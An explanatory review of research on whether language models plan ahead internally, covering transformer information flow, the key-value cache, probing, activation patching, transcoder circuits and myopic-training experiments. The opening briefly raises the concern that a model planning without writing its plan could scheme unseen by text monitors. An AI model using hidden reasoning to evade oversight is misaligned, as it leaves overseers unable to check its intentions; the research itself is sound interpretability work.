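# Do language models plan ahead internally, and does an unwritten plan survive into the next reply?

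## How does a language model carry information from one word to the next?

A language model is a neural network that takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software then picks one piece, adds it to the end and feeds the longer text back in. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way. The network only has to supply the next piece, which does not obviously require planning, but some completions look as if it had chosen a word before writing the words that lead up to it. The question also matters in practice because, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a model that can plan without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting whoever monitors its text.

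One of their test sentences begins "Someone who handles financial records is", and a natural continuation is "an accountant". The article is "an" only because "accountant" starts with a vowel, so it depends on a noun that has not been written yet.

*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a guessing game that raises a different puzzle. A model is told to think of a whole number within a range and keep it secret. It confirms that it has thought of one, and the user then asks whether the number is, say, 7. A person playing honestly would have a number in mind by then, but it is less clear what the model has, because the number appears nowhere in the text. Unlike "accountant", which appears one word later, the secret number may never appear, and the user's message comes between the model's confirmation and its answer. Both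 puzzles depend on what the network can pass along besides the words.

### From text to probabilities

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 151,669 for Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Software splits the text into tokens and looks up each token's list of numbers in a table that covers the whole vocabulary. This list is the first hidden state at the token's position. The network then revises the hidden state in stages called layers. Qwen3 models have between 28 and 94 layers, depending on size. Each layer produces a new hidden state of the same length at every position. In Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, each hidden state has 2,560 numbers.

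*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes a layer as a read step, which is attention, followed by a compute step. In attention, the network derives a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers, from the hidden state at each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then adds up the values at those positions, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. The compute step then works on each position separately. Since attention uses only the current and earlier positions, the hidden state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point.

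A forward pass is one run through all the layers. At the end, the network turns the top layer's hidden state at the last position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The software then picks a token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". At the bottom of the network, the position of "Dallas" holds only the table entry for that word. Further up, the representation of Dallas activates a representation of Texas, which the text never mentions. Meanwhile, the word "capital" strengthens a tendency to name a capital city. The representation of Texas and this tendency together favour "Austin", which becomes the most probable token at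 the top of the network. The software adds "Austin" to the text, and the next forward pass opens a new position that starts from the table entry for "Austin".

The researchers tested the middle step by replacing the model's representation of Texas with one of California, taken from a parallel sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The model also used a shortcut to "Austin" that skipped Texas, alongside the two-step route. The researchers' method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the Dallas example is probably clearer than most, but it does show that a forward pass can produce an intermediate result that doesn't appear in the text.

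### Which way a result can travel

The representation of Texas appeared partway up the network, and the layer where a result appears determines which later computations can use it. Attention in each layer reads the hidden states produced by the layer just below. If a result first appears after layer 30 of a 40-layer model, layer 31 at every later position can read it and the layers above can build on it, but layers 1 to 30 at those positions have no access to it. A result that first appears after layer 40 feeds the probabilities for the next token, but no later position can read it.

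Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write this rule as two channels. Let h(i, ℓ) stand for the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ, and L for the number of layers:

- Attention: h(i, ℓ) → h(j, ℓ+1), where j is the same position or any later one.
- The written token: h(i, L) → probabilities → token i+1 → h(i+1, 0).

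Attention carries information only from lower layers to higher ones. Information at the top layer can return to the bottom only through the token that the software picks, so the model has to write a finished result down before it can process that result again from the first layer. *Turbo Connection* (2026) describes written step-by-step reasoning as a way to pass information from higher layers to lower ones, one token at a time. Without writing, the longest chain of dependent steps grows only with the number of layers, as *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes, though a model can also spread work over many positions at once.

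Because of this rule, a model can fail on questions like the one about Dallas. Sometimes it computes the first step in such a late layer that too few layers remain for the second. In a 2024 experiment that Tirosh and colleagues cite, Biran and colleagues copied the late result back into an earlier layer. This corrected up to 66% of the failures, showing that in those cases the model had computed the fact it needed, but too late to use it.

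A token can carry far less information than a hidden state has room to store. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates that a token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 17 bits (log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17.2), or the answers to about 17 yes-or-no questions. A hidden state of 2,560 numbers, at 16 bits each, takes up 40,960 bits. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) uses a figure of 15 bits per token and puts the ratio at about 2,700 to one. The token and hidden-state figures are both upper limits. The 40,960 bits measure storage space, and a later layer may be able to use only a small part of what is stored. A token carries the full 17 bits only when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. If the model gave a word a probability of 99%, seeing that word adds almost no information.

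A single token can carry more than the 3.3 bits needed for a number between 1 and 10, so limited capacity alone does not explain the number game. The model could use a token to carry the number forward, but the rules of the game forbid it.

The rule allows a model to carry a plan for "accountant" past the word "an". At the position of "is", the network could form a representation of "accountant" that makes "an" more likely. After the model writes "an", computation at the new position starts at the bottom layer with the table entry for "an", but the upper layers there can still use the representation of "accountant" from the position before. Only experiments on particular models can show whether this happens.

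This section has described the standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, which some researchers are trying to change. Coconut, a design from 2024, feeds the top hidden state back into the bottom of the network. Tirosh and colleagues feed back a trimmed list of next-token probabilities along with the chosen token. They tested this on a task in which each step reshuffles five objects and the model must give the final order. A standard two-layer model, even after eight times the usual training, solved sequences of up to 6 steps and did no better than chance from 12 steps on. A model of the same depth with the feedback channel, which learned from a version trained one step at a time, got 96% right at 32 steps, although it trained on sequences of at most 16. This is a toy task, but the result supports the view that standard models are limited by the lack of feedback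 from the top of the network to the bottom.

### The key-value cache

To write each new token, the network needs the keys and values of all earlier positions at every layer. Recomputing them every time would be slow, so the software stores them in the key-value cache. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cache takes 136 kilobytes per token for Gemma 3-4B and passed 100 megabytes over a 20-turn conversation. All of it can be recomputed from the earlier tokens, so the cache is not a private memory where the model could keep a secret number independently of the text.

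The text determines every number in the cache, even though the cache holds far more numbers than the text has letters. To get a value, the network rescales a hidden state and multiplies it by a table of weights. To get a key, it does the same with another table and then rotates the result by an amount that depends only on the position. The weights do not change while the model is in use, so the hidden states determine the keys and values. The hidden states after each layer follow from those after the layer below, and the first layer starts from the table entries for the tokens in the text. If the cache is deleted, running the same text through the network again reproduces its contents.

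Qasim and colleagues tested this on six small models. Each model wrote 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always choosing the most probable token. Without the cache, the model reprocessed the whole text for every new token. The outputs matched token for token in all six models, but the runs without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. In another test, they replaced the hidden states for a question about the language of France with those for a question about the capital of Australia. The model answered "Canberra" no matter which layer they made the swap at. In Gemma, most layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. A shortcut that rebuilt keys from saved hidden states failed in those layers because it used the wrong position numbers, but rerunning the full text still worked.

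Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, seem to report the opposite. They compared cached and uncached runs of three models on school mathematics problems, and the two texts differed in every case. The cause is rounding. Cached and uncached runs add the same numbers in different orders, and the order affects the result because computers keep only a limited number of digits. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), computing (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while computing 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The differences between the texts disappeared when Chodavarapu and Xu switched from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic.

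Output length may explain part of the disagreement. Qasim and colleagues stopped after 30 tokens, whereas Chodavarapu and Xu let their models write up to 128. A longer output is likely to have more points where two tokens are almost equally probable and a tiny error can change which one is chosen. The two teams also used different software and number formats. *The Illusion of Equivalence* overstates its case in calling cached and recomputed runs fundamentally non-equivalent, since it also treats them as mathematically the same. Rounding can change which word the model produces, but that is no reason to think the old cache held information that the rebuilt one lacks.

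### Where chance comes in

Given the same text and the same order of arithmetic, the forward pass produces the same probabilities every time. The randomness comes afterwards, when the software draws a token using those probabilities. If "know" has a probability of 50% and "have" 44%, the software will write "know" in about half of the runs. Users can also set the software to always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding or temperature zero and in theory removes the randomness.

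In practice, rounding can also change which word the model picks. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared runs of the same question on different hardware set-ups, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. At the token where two runs first differed, one gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. In the second run, a gap of a hundredth of a percentage point decided the word, and the rest of the answer followed from it.

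Thinking Machines had a large Qwen3 model answer "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 runs began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts varied because a server computes several requests together, and the number of requests in the group affects the order in which it adds numbers. When the engineers made that order the same for every group size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

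Two runs of the same transcript can diverge significantly only once they produce different tokens. From then on, their texts and hidden states differ. In the number game, the random draws made before the question determine how the model words its acknowledgement, and they leave no record of a number unless that wording reveals one.

### Three boundaries

People who ask whether a model "remembers" a plan may have any of three boundaries in mind, and what gets across differs.

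Within a reply, a language model carries a great deal of information from one token to the next. The new position receives the chosen token as input at the bottom layer. It can also read the hidden states of every earlier position, each from the next layer up. A plan to write "accountant" could therefore carry over before the word is written. The top hidden state and the record of which other tokens were nearly chosen are lost, except where a later position can work them out again.

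A language model carries information across the end of a reply the same way it does within one. The network processes the user's message as more tokens after the old ones, and it can still read the hidden states from its own earlier words. If the server has deleted the cache in the meantime, the software rebuilds those states from the text, and they are the same apart from rounding. When the question comes, the upper layers can therefore use whatever the network computed while it wrote "I've thought of an integer", though all of it follows from the text.

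Independent re-runs of one transcript share only its text. Huang and colleagues used such re-runs to test the number game. They kept the instruction and the acknowledgement fixed, added a single question at the end ("is it 1?", "is it 2?" and so on), and ran each version 200 times, so the answer to one question never became part of the text for another. An experimenter can't do this with a person, who cannot go back to the moment of choosing and face a different question with the same number in mind. The model's hidden states are the same in every run up to the point where the questions differ, apart from rounding. If all the runs hold the same number at that point, the shared text must already have determined it.

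## What would count as planning ahead?

Researchers agree that a plan needs some internal representation of a word the model has not written yet. They disagree about what that representation has to do, so the same model can count as planning or improvising depending on the definition. Improvising means choosing a constrained word, such as a rhyme, only when the model reaches that word's position.

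### Reading later text from the present state

Under the weakest definition, a model plans ahead if its later output can be predicted from its current hidden states. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier. They run the model on many texts, save the hidden state at one position and layer, and record what the model went on to write. They then train the probe on most of these pairs and test it on the rest. If it beats chance, the hidden state contained information about the later text. *Future Lens* (2023) showed that a single hidden state can be used to predict some of the tokens after the next one. These tokens were easiest to predict from the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to predict from the last layers.

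Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, treat this kind of success as planning. They say a model shows "response planning" if a probe on the prompt's hidden states can predict some attribute of the whole response before the model has written any of it. They tried six attributes:

- the length of the response
- the number of steps in a solution
- the animal that appears in a story
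- the multiple-choice answer that follows an explanation
- whether an answer will be correct
- whether the model's verdict on a statement will match the facts

In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the probes beat the baseline on all six, and they kept working on datasets they had not trained on. When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did far worse than the probe. The researchers leave open whether the information they found influences the response.

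*ParaScopes* (Nicky Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar definition: a model plans a paragraph if information about it can be decoded before the model writes it. In earlier work, *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues copied hidden states from the blank line between two paragraphs into another context and found that this transferred information about the next paragraph. For *ParaScopes*, the researchers saved the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, at the blank line. In one test, they inserted these states into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model write. In another, they trained a linear map from the states to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, which a separate model turned back into text.

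The two methods scored 0.43 and 0.55 for similarity to the real next paragraph. An empty prompt scored 0.20, a prompt containing the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50, and the model scored 0.82 when given the whole preceding text. The hidden states therefore provided about as much information about the coming paragraph as its first five tokens would, and most of that information was about its subject. The linear map recovered a related subject area 76% of the time but moderately specific details only 3% of the time.

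Pochinkov and colleagues concede two weaknesses in their definition. A powerful decoder may use correlations to infer a plan the model doesn't have, and a failure to decode a plan doesn't prove there is none.

Hanna and Ameisen object to the weak definition. Suppose a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When it reaches 6, a probe can predict that 12 will come three numbers later, but the model only has to add two each time. A model that writes the same token forever is even more predictable, and it has nothing to plan. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) still uses the weak definition when it infers forward planning from hidden states that predict later numbers in a model's output.

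A tougher test compares the probe with a predictor that sees only the text. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each. Another model marked 23,355 events in the stories and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the world of the story. At the end of each event, probes predicted the labels of the events to come. In every model, the probes beat the base rates for at least the next four events. Jung and colleagues then trained the same kind of classifier on a separate Google model's numerical summaries of the story so far. The probes reliably beat these text-only predictors for the next event but not for later ones. Much of the probes' success on later events may therefore come from what any reader would expect from the story so far.

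Even this comparison can't isolate a plan. The text determines every hidden state, so a good enough text-only predictor could in principle recover whatever the probe found. If the probe beats a weaker predictor, the model has already done some of the computation needed for the prediction, but it has to do some of that computation anyway to choose the next token.

### Information that the model uses

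To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output. In activation patching, for example, they run the model on two prompts, copy a hidden state from the first run into the second, and let the model continue. If the output moves towards what the first prompt would have produced, something in the copied state caused the shift.

Hanna and Ameisen applied this to Dong and colleagues' animal task, in which the model reads the first sentence of a children's story and adds a sentence that introduces a new animal. The probe result replicated in Llama-3-8B, with scores of 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1, but several other models scored below 0.5. Hanna and Ameisen then paired prompts that led to different animals and copied the hidden states at the last token of one prompt, at every layer, into the other. The model switched to the other prompt's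 animal in less than 10% of cases and kept its original animal in more than 70%.

A probe can succeed here without the model having a plan. A story that opens at a pond makes a frog more likely, so a probe can predict the frog by detecting the pond, even if the model chooses the animal only when it reaches that word. But the patch replaced only one position, and the model could still use the rest of its original prompt. If the choice of animal was spread over several positions, this test would have missed most of it. The patch affected Llama-3-8B, the only model that Dong and colleagues had also used, more than it affected the others.

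*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives a starker example, in which a model predicts symbols generated by a process with unseen states. A probe on OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, could accurately estimate the unseen state, but replacing the model's entire hidden state did not steer its predictions.

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a chosen vector to its hidden states. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) subtract the average hidden state for lines ending in one rhyme from the average for lines ending in another, then add 1.5 times the difference at a single token. Jung and colleagues took a direction from their probe for relationship events and added it at every token of a new story. At one of the higher strengths, the average share of such events in OLMo's stories rose by 17 percentage points, and it fell by 24 when they reversed the direction.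 But a direction that predicts well may not be useful for control. Gemma had the most accurate probes of the four models, yet at higher strengths its share fell whether they added the direction or reversed it, and the text often broke down.

Successful steering shows that intervening at that point can change the output, but the model may not use that direction without the intervention. Steering can also appear to succeed without having the intended effect. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) injected a new rhyme word at a line break. In 703 of 720 samples, the model wrote that word at the start of the next line and the rhyme did not change. A test that checked only whether the injected word appeared would have counted those samples as successes.

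Patching avoids part of this problem because the model itself produced the copied state, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a strength. It can still carry over too much, since the state at the last position of a prompt reflects the whole prompt. Jacopin therefore copied states between poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, so that the patch could transfer only that word and the rhyme.

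### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning requires one internal representation to have two effects. Given an input of n tokens, it must cause the model to write a particular token or concept t at a position n + k beyond the next token (k > 1), which they call forward planning. It must also cause the model to write a context that "licenses" t, meaning one in which t fits, which they call backward planning.

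Their example of forward planning that doesn't affect the words in between is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may form a representation of Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would write "is" whether or not it knew the capital, so the representation doesn't change that word. In "an accountant", by contrast, the article has to fit the noun.

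Maar and colleagues divide planning in the same way. They add that planning succeeds only if the words in between make the goal word more likely. They test this by taking a line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removing its last word and the line before it, and having the model supply an ending. If the model picks the intended rhyme more often than chance, the rest of the line made that word more likely. This is a strict requirement, because an intervention can change the words in between without the new words making the goal word any likelier, as Hanna and Ameisen saw in their own rhyme tests.

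Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find representations that might have both effects. A transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate the compute step of one layer using a long list of features, almost all of which are zero for any given text. Their transcoders for Qwen3 have 163,840 features per layer. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. They then draw a circuit, a graph with arrows from the input tokens through the features to the next-token probabilities. Each arrow has a number for how strongly one feature directly raises or lowers another.

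A circuit can show a route that a probe or a patch would not reveal, such as one from a feature for "accountant" to a feature that favours "an". But it is incomplete, because the calculation holds attention fixed and so omits any effect a feature has on which earlier positions the model attends to. The transcoder also reproduces the layer imperfectly, and researchers add the difference back as an unexplained error. A circuit would also miss a plan that no feature represents. To check a circuit, Hanna and Ameisen set its planning features to zero, or to five times their usual value, and look at what the model writes.

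### Criteria for an automatic test

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, wanted criteria that software could largely apply by itself. They use sparse autoencoders, close relatives of transcoders that break a layer's output into features. For a next token yₙ and a later token yₘ, they define:

- Future-token encoding: yₘ is among the K tokens that the feature most strongly promotes.
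- Precursor influence: subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes yₙ, changes at least one token between yₙ and yₘ, and removes yₘ from the output.

A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. A feature that encodes yₘ but affects the output only immediately before yₘ counts as improvisation. A feature that encodes no later token counts as neither.

In one of their examples, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, writes code to sort a list of pairs by the second item. The code needs a comma and then an instruction that ends in "x[1]". When the model is about to write the comma, a feature that promotes "1" is already active. If the researchers suppress that feature, the model closes the bracket instead, "1" never appears, and the program fails its tests.

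Nainani and colleagues also have a "can't say" class. It covers cases where suppression turns the output into nonsense and cases where the later token is already in the prompt, since the feature may only be tracking the prompt. In one program, suppressing a feature for "for" met both criteria for planning, but the prompt already contained "for". Of 60 problems that the instruction-tuned model solved, they found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and reached no verdict on the other 36.

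The criteria are still too easy to meet. In another reported planning case, the model writes the formula for the nth tetrahedral number, n(n+1)(n+2)/6. The method traces a plan for the "2" back to the lowest layer at the word "find" in the task description. But "find" comes before the words that say what to find, so the feature there cannot be a plan for a formula that nobody has asked for yet. Suppressing it more likely disturbed how the model processed the task. Once an intervention changes the next token, the rest of the output usually changes too, so precursor influence is easy to show. A long program also gives a feature's ten most promoted tokens many chances to match a token as common as "2".

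### Where a plan is stored and where it acts

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguishes information that is present in the model from information that the model uses. A position and layer hold a planning-compatible representation if a probe there predicts the later word substantially better than probes at other positions. They form a causally active planning site if replacing the hidden state there with one from a run with a different target rhyme substantially shifts the output towards that rhyme. Neither definition gives a threshold for "substantially".

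Comparing probes at different positions guards against mistaking ordinary predictability for a plan. In a control test on general text, Ma and Rui's probes got steadily worse the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. They did far better at the line break in a rhyming couplet, although the rhyme was also about eight tokens away on average. Jung and colleagues' probes could predict several events ahead because they predicted only the type of event, which is much easier than predicting the exact word.

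A probe can do well at the line break just because attention copied the earlier rhyme word there, even if no later computation uses the copy. Nearly all of Ma and Rui's models had the information at the line break but didn't rely on it.

The position of a patch also matters. Replacing the hidden state at the rhyme word changes the rhyme, but mostly by giving the model a different word to rhyme with. A patch just before the final word could change the rhyme even if the model were improvising. Jacopin therefore splits the claim that a model plans its rhymes into three: an intervention works at only one position, that position comes before the line, and a representation of the planned word is active there. An intervention that works at only one position is compatible with improvisation unless the other two claims also hold.

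### Three cases compared

The table below applies the definitions to the counting model, the Texas sentence and "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". It assumes that the counting model adds two to the latest number, that a representation of Austin is active at "Texas", and that a representation of "accountant" is active at "is" and makes "an" more likely.

Two of the results fit the definitions poorly. Counting can pass Ma and Rui's patching test, because patching in a hidden state from a run of odd numbers could change the next number, and all later numbers would follow from it. "An accountant" fails Nainani and colleagues' test if we take their wording literally. They require a change in a token between the next token and the planned one, and here no token lies between them, although they say their criteria work at any distance.

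| Definition | 0, 2, 4, 6, … | The capital of Texas is Austin | … is an accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later output is decodable (Dong and colleagues; Pochinkov and colleagues) | Planning | Planning, if a probe can read "Austin" at "Texas" | Planning, if a probe can read "accountant" at "is" |
| Forward and backward planning (Hanna and Ameisen; Maar and colleagues) | No planning | Forward planning only | Planning |
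| Future-token encoding and precursor influence (Nainani and colleagues) | No planning | No planning, because "is" stays the same; not improvisation either, because an early change removes "Austin" | Planning only if the change from "an" to "a" is enough |
| Planning-compatible representation (Ma and Rui) | No, because no position stands out | Only if "Austin" is easier to read at "Texas" than elsewhere | Only if "accountant" is easier to read at "is" than elsewhere |
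| Causally active planning site (Ma and Rui) | Possibly, through the next number | Yes, if a state from a sentence about California leads to "Sacramento" | Yes, if a state from a sentence about another job leads to that job |

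## Does training on next-word prediction reward preparing for later words?

Language models get most of their training from existing text. At each position, the model is scored only on the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training can still reward preparing for later tokens, because later positions can use hidden states from earlier ones. When a result computed early improves a later prediction, training rewards the early computation too.

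### Where the training signal goes

The penalty at each position is called the loss. At position i it is

ℓᵢ = −log p(token i+1 | tokens 1 to i)

The loss on a token is 0 if the model gave that token a probability of 100%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. The total loss L is the sum of these losses, ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ. The training software computes the gradient of L, which shows how L would change if each weight changed slightly, and then adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers L.

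The model uses the same weights at every position. To separate what each position contributes, Wu and colleagues imagine that position i has its own copy of the weights, θᵢ. The gradient is then a double sum:

∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ

Terms with j < i are missing because a position cannot affect earlier ones. The table shows the remaining terms for three positions in "The capital of Texas is Austin".

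| Weights used at | Loss at "of" (next token "Texas") | Loss at "Texas" (next token "is") | Loss at "is" (next token "Austin") |
|---|---|---|---|
| "of" | diagonal | off-diagonal | off-diagonal |
| "Texas" | none | diagonal | off-diagonal |
| "is" | none | none | diagonal |

The diagonal terms reward each position for predicting its own next token, and the off-diagonal terms reward it for helping later positions predict theirs. For example, the off-diagonal term in the second row rewards the model for working out "Austin" at "Texas". This doesn't help it predict "is", but the upper layers at "is" can read the result and predict "Austin" more easily.

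In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant," by contrast, a representation of "accountant" at "is" makes "an" more likely. Because "an" is the next token, the diagonal term already rewards that representation. Training can therefore encourage the kind of planning that Hanna and Ameisen look for even without the off-diagonal terms.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues asked why next-token training produces hidden states that help predict several later tokens, as Pal and colleagues had found in *Future Lens*. They named two possible explanations:

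- Pre-caching: the model computes something at one position because later positions will need it, even if it is irrelevant to the next token.
- Breadcrumbs: the model computes only what helps with the next token, and some of this happens to help later positions as well.

To tell them apart, Wu and colleagues trained models without the off-diagonal terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier hidden states, but the loss at one position no longer changes how the model computes the states before it, so any useful information in those states is a breadcrumb.

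The myopia gap is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model of the same design can reach. A large gap means good predictions on a given kind of text require pre-caching. Wu and colleagues proved that myopic training leads to a myopic model under certain conditions, including that the loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Real networks don't satisfy that condition, so the researchers estimate the gap by training one model myopically and another in the ordinary way.

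### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which a model should benefit from pre-caching. At each step n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It must output

yₙ = zₙ · [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ

The model only has to copy the current number when the switch is off, but it needs the sines of the ten previous numbers when the switch is on. A two-layer model can prepare by computing sin(10xₙ) in its first layer at every step, so that the second layer only has to add up ten results. Without preparation, the second layer has to compute all ten sines at once.

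At p = 0.01, the switch is on at one step in a hundred, so about 90% of the sines computed in advance are never used (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Ordinary training still produced a model that computed them in advance. Its loss, measured as the distance from the correct number divided by p, was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. At higher values of p, the ordinary model's loss stayed below 0.02, while the myopic model's never fell below 0.97.

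Probes confirmed that the ordinary model had computed the sine early. After the first layer, the hidden state at each step contained the sine of the current number. The sines of earlier numbers appeared only after the second layer. The probes could not have computed the sine themselves, because they could fit only straight-line relationships and xₙ has almost no straight-line relationship with sin(10xₙ).

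This experiment shows that off-diagonal gradients can teach a transformer to pre-cache, even when the preparation rarely helps. But the researchers designed the task so that a small model would fail without pre-caching, and ordinary text may seldom require it.

### What happens on ordinary text

Wu and colleagues also trained models on text, using the 124-million-parameter design of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. Ordinary training reached a loss of 3.28 and myopic training 3.40, so the myopic model typically gave the correct token a probability about 11% lower. A third model, which had no access to earlier hidden states, had a loss of 5.33. Access to earlier states therefore lowered the loss by 2.05 under ordinary training. The myopic model kept about 94% of that benefit, which means that breadcrumbs account for most of it at this scale.

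A small gap shows that a model could do nearly as well without pre-caching, but the ordinary model might still be doing a lot of it. To check, Wu and colleagues trained another model that read its earlier hidden states from the finished ordinary model. Because those states supplied everything it needed from the past, the new model could be trained solely to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so ordinary training had apparently given up very little accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones.

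On passages from books, the myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the start, where there was little earlier text to draw on, but fell behind as the text got longer.

Wu and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the myopia gap grew with size, which they take as a sign that larger models pre-cache more. But they didn't have enough data to train the larger models from scratch, so both versions started from Pythia models that had already had ordinary training. The myopic versions had to unlearn any pre-caching and find a substitute within 10 million sequences of 64 tokens each. Part of the gap's growth may reflect how hard that is for a large model. The 64-token sequences also left out any benefit from preparing further ahead.

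If pre-caching takes up capacity that the next token could use, separating it from next-token prediction should help. Monea, Godey and colleagues tested this in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) by adding an extra position after every token. The model predicts the next token at the extra position, which later tokens can read only for a short while. The original position remains readable, so it can specialise in storing information. The change lowered the loss by 0.042 to 0.068 in models from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and larger models benefited more.

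Much of that benefit came from the extra computation. When Monea and colleagues gave a model the same extra positions but made them do both jobs, it did only about 0.02 worse than the separated design at every size. Wu and colleagues' model gained about as much when another model handled the earlier positions. The experiments are too different for the match to mean much, but both suggest that the two jobs compete and that this hurts prediction only slightly.

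### Features with no immediate use

A model may also compute something at a position where it is useless simply because it uses the same weights everywhere. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing. A model that learns to recall state capitals because it often has to name them may also recall "Austin" at a position where nothing needs it. Rofin and colleagues therefore split the gradient for a given hidden state into three parts:

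- direct: from the next token's loss, through this hidden state
- pre-cached: from later losses, through this hidden state
- shared: from any loss, by routes that bypass this hidden state but change the same weights

They applied this to a small model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier work had found that such models represent the state of the board, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. For those squares, the direct part of the gradient had no clear effect, while the pre-cached and shared parts both helped the model learn them. They estimated that the shared part contributed several times more than the pre-cached part. A feature with no immediate use is therefore weak evidence that the model is preparing for anything.

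Rofin and colleagues also trained small models on simple children's stories. The myopic models had a loss of 3.29, against 2.53 for ordinary ones. This gap is about six times the one Wu and colleagues found, but the two are not comparable because the training methods differed. Wu and colleagues let a later loss adjust the weights that turn earlier hidden states into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues blocked that, so their myopic models had much less opportunity to learn how to use earlier tokens. Even so, these models represented parts of speech and grammatical roles about as well as the ordinary models. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracked how far into the story a token was.

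Retraining a large model to track its gradients would take too much compute, so Rofin and colleagues used an approximation for Gemma 2 2B. They deleted one feature at one token and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then divided the total change at later positions by the change in the immediate prediction. This ratio is high for features that mainly affect later predictions. Features with very high or very low ratios were often related to programming code or other formal structure.

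Rofin and colleagues then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one from a single hidden state, much as *Future Lens* had done. If pre-caching explained this ability, the map should rely mostly on features with high ratios. It relied on them less than on the other features at every distance. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and conclude that look-ahead doesn't come from implicit planning.

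The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The map reflects what helps on average across a large collection of text, where most later words are predictable from the topic and the grammar. If the model planned only occasionally, such as for a rhyme, this would barely affect the average. A plan can also affect the next token. Deleting a feature for "accountant" would change the prediction of "an", which lowers the feature's ratio. The feature then looks less like pre-caching, even though it fits Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning.

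### How far ahead the information reaches

How much a model prepares also depends on what it has to write. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compared small models on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through a network of numbered points. They trained a separate neural network to compress the prompt's hidden states into a single code, and did the same for the final hidden state before each token of the answer. They then measured the mutual information between the codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

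In the grammar task, the prompt's code had the most mutual information with the first token of the answer, and only about a fifth as much with the token ten places later. In the path-finding task, the mutual information stayed high. For paths with two points between the start and the goal, the prompt's code shared more information with the second point than with the first, even though the model writes the first one earlier. The second point is next to the goal, so a model that works backwards would find it first.

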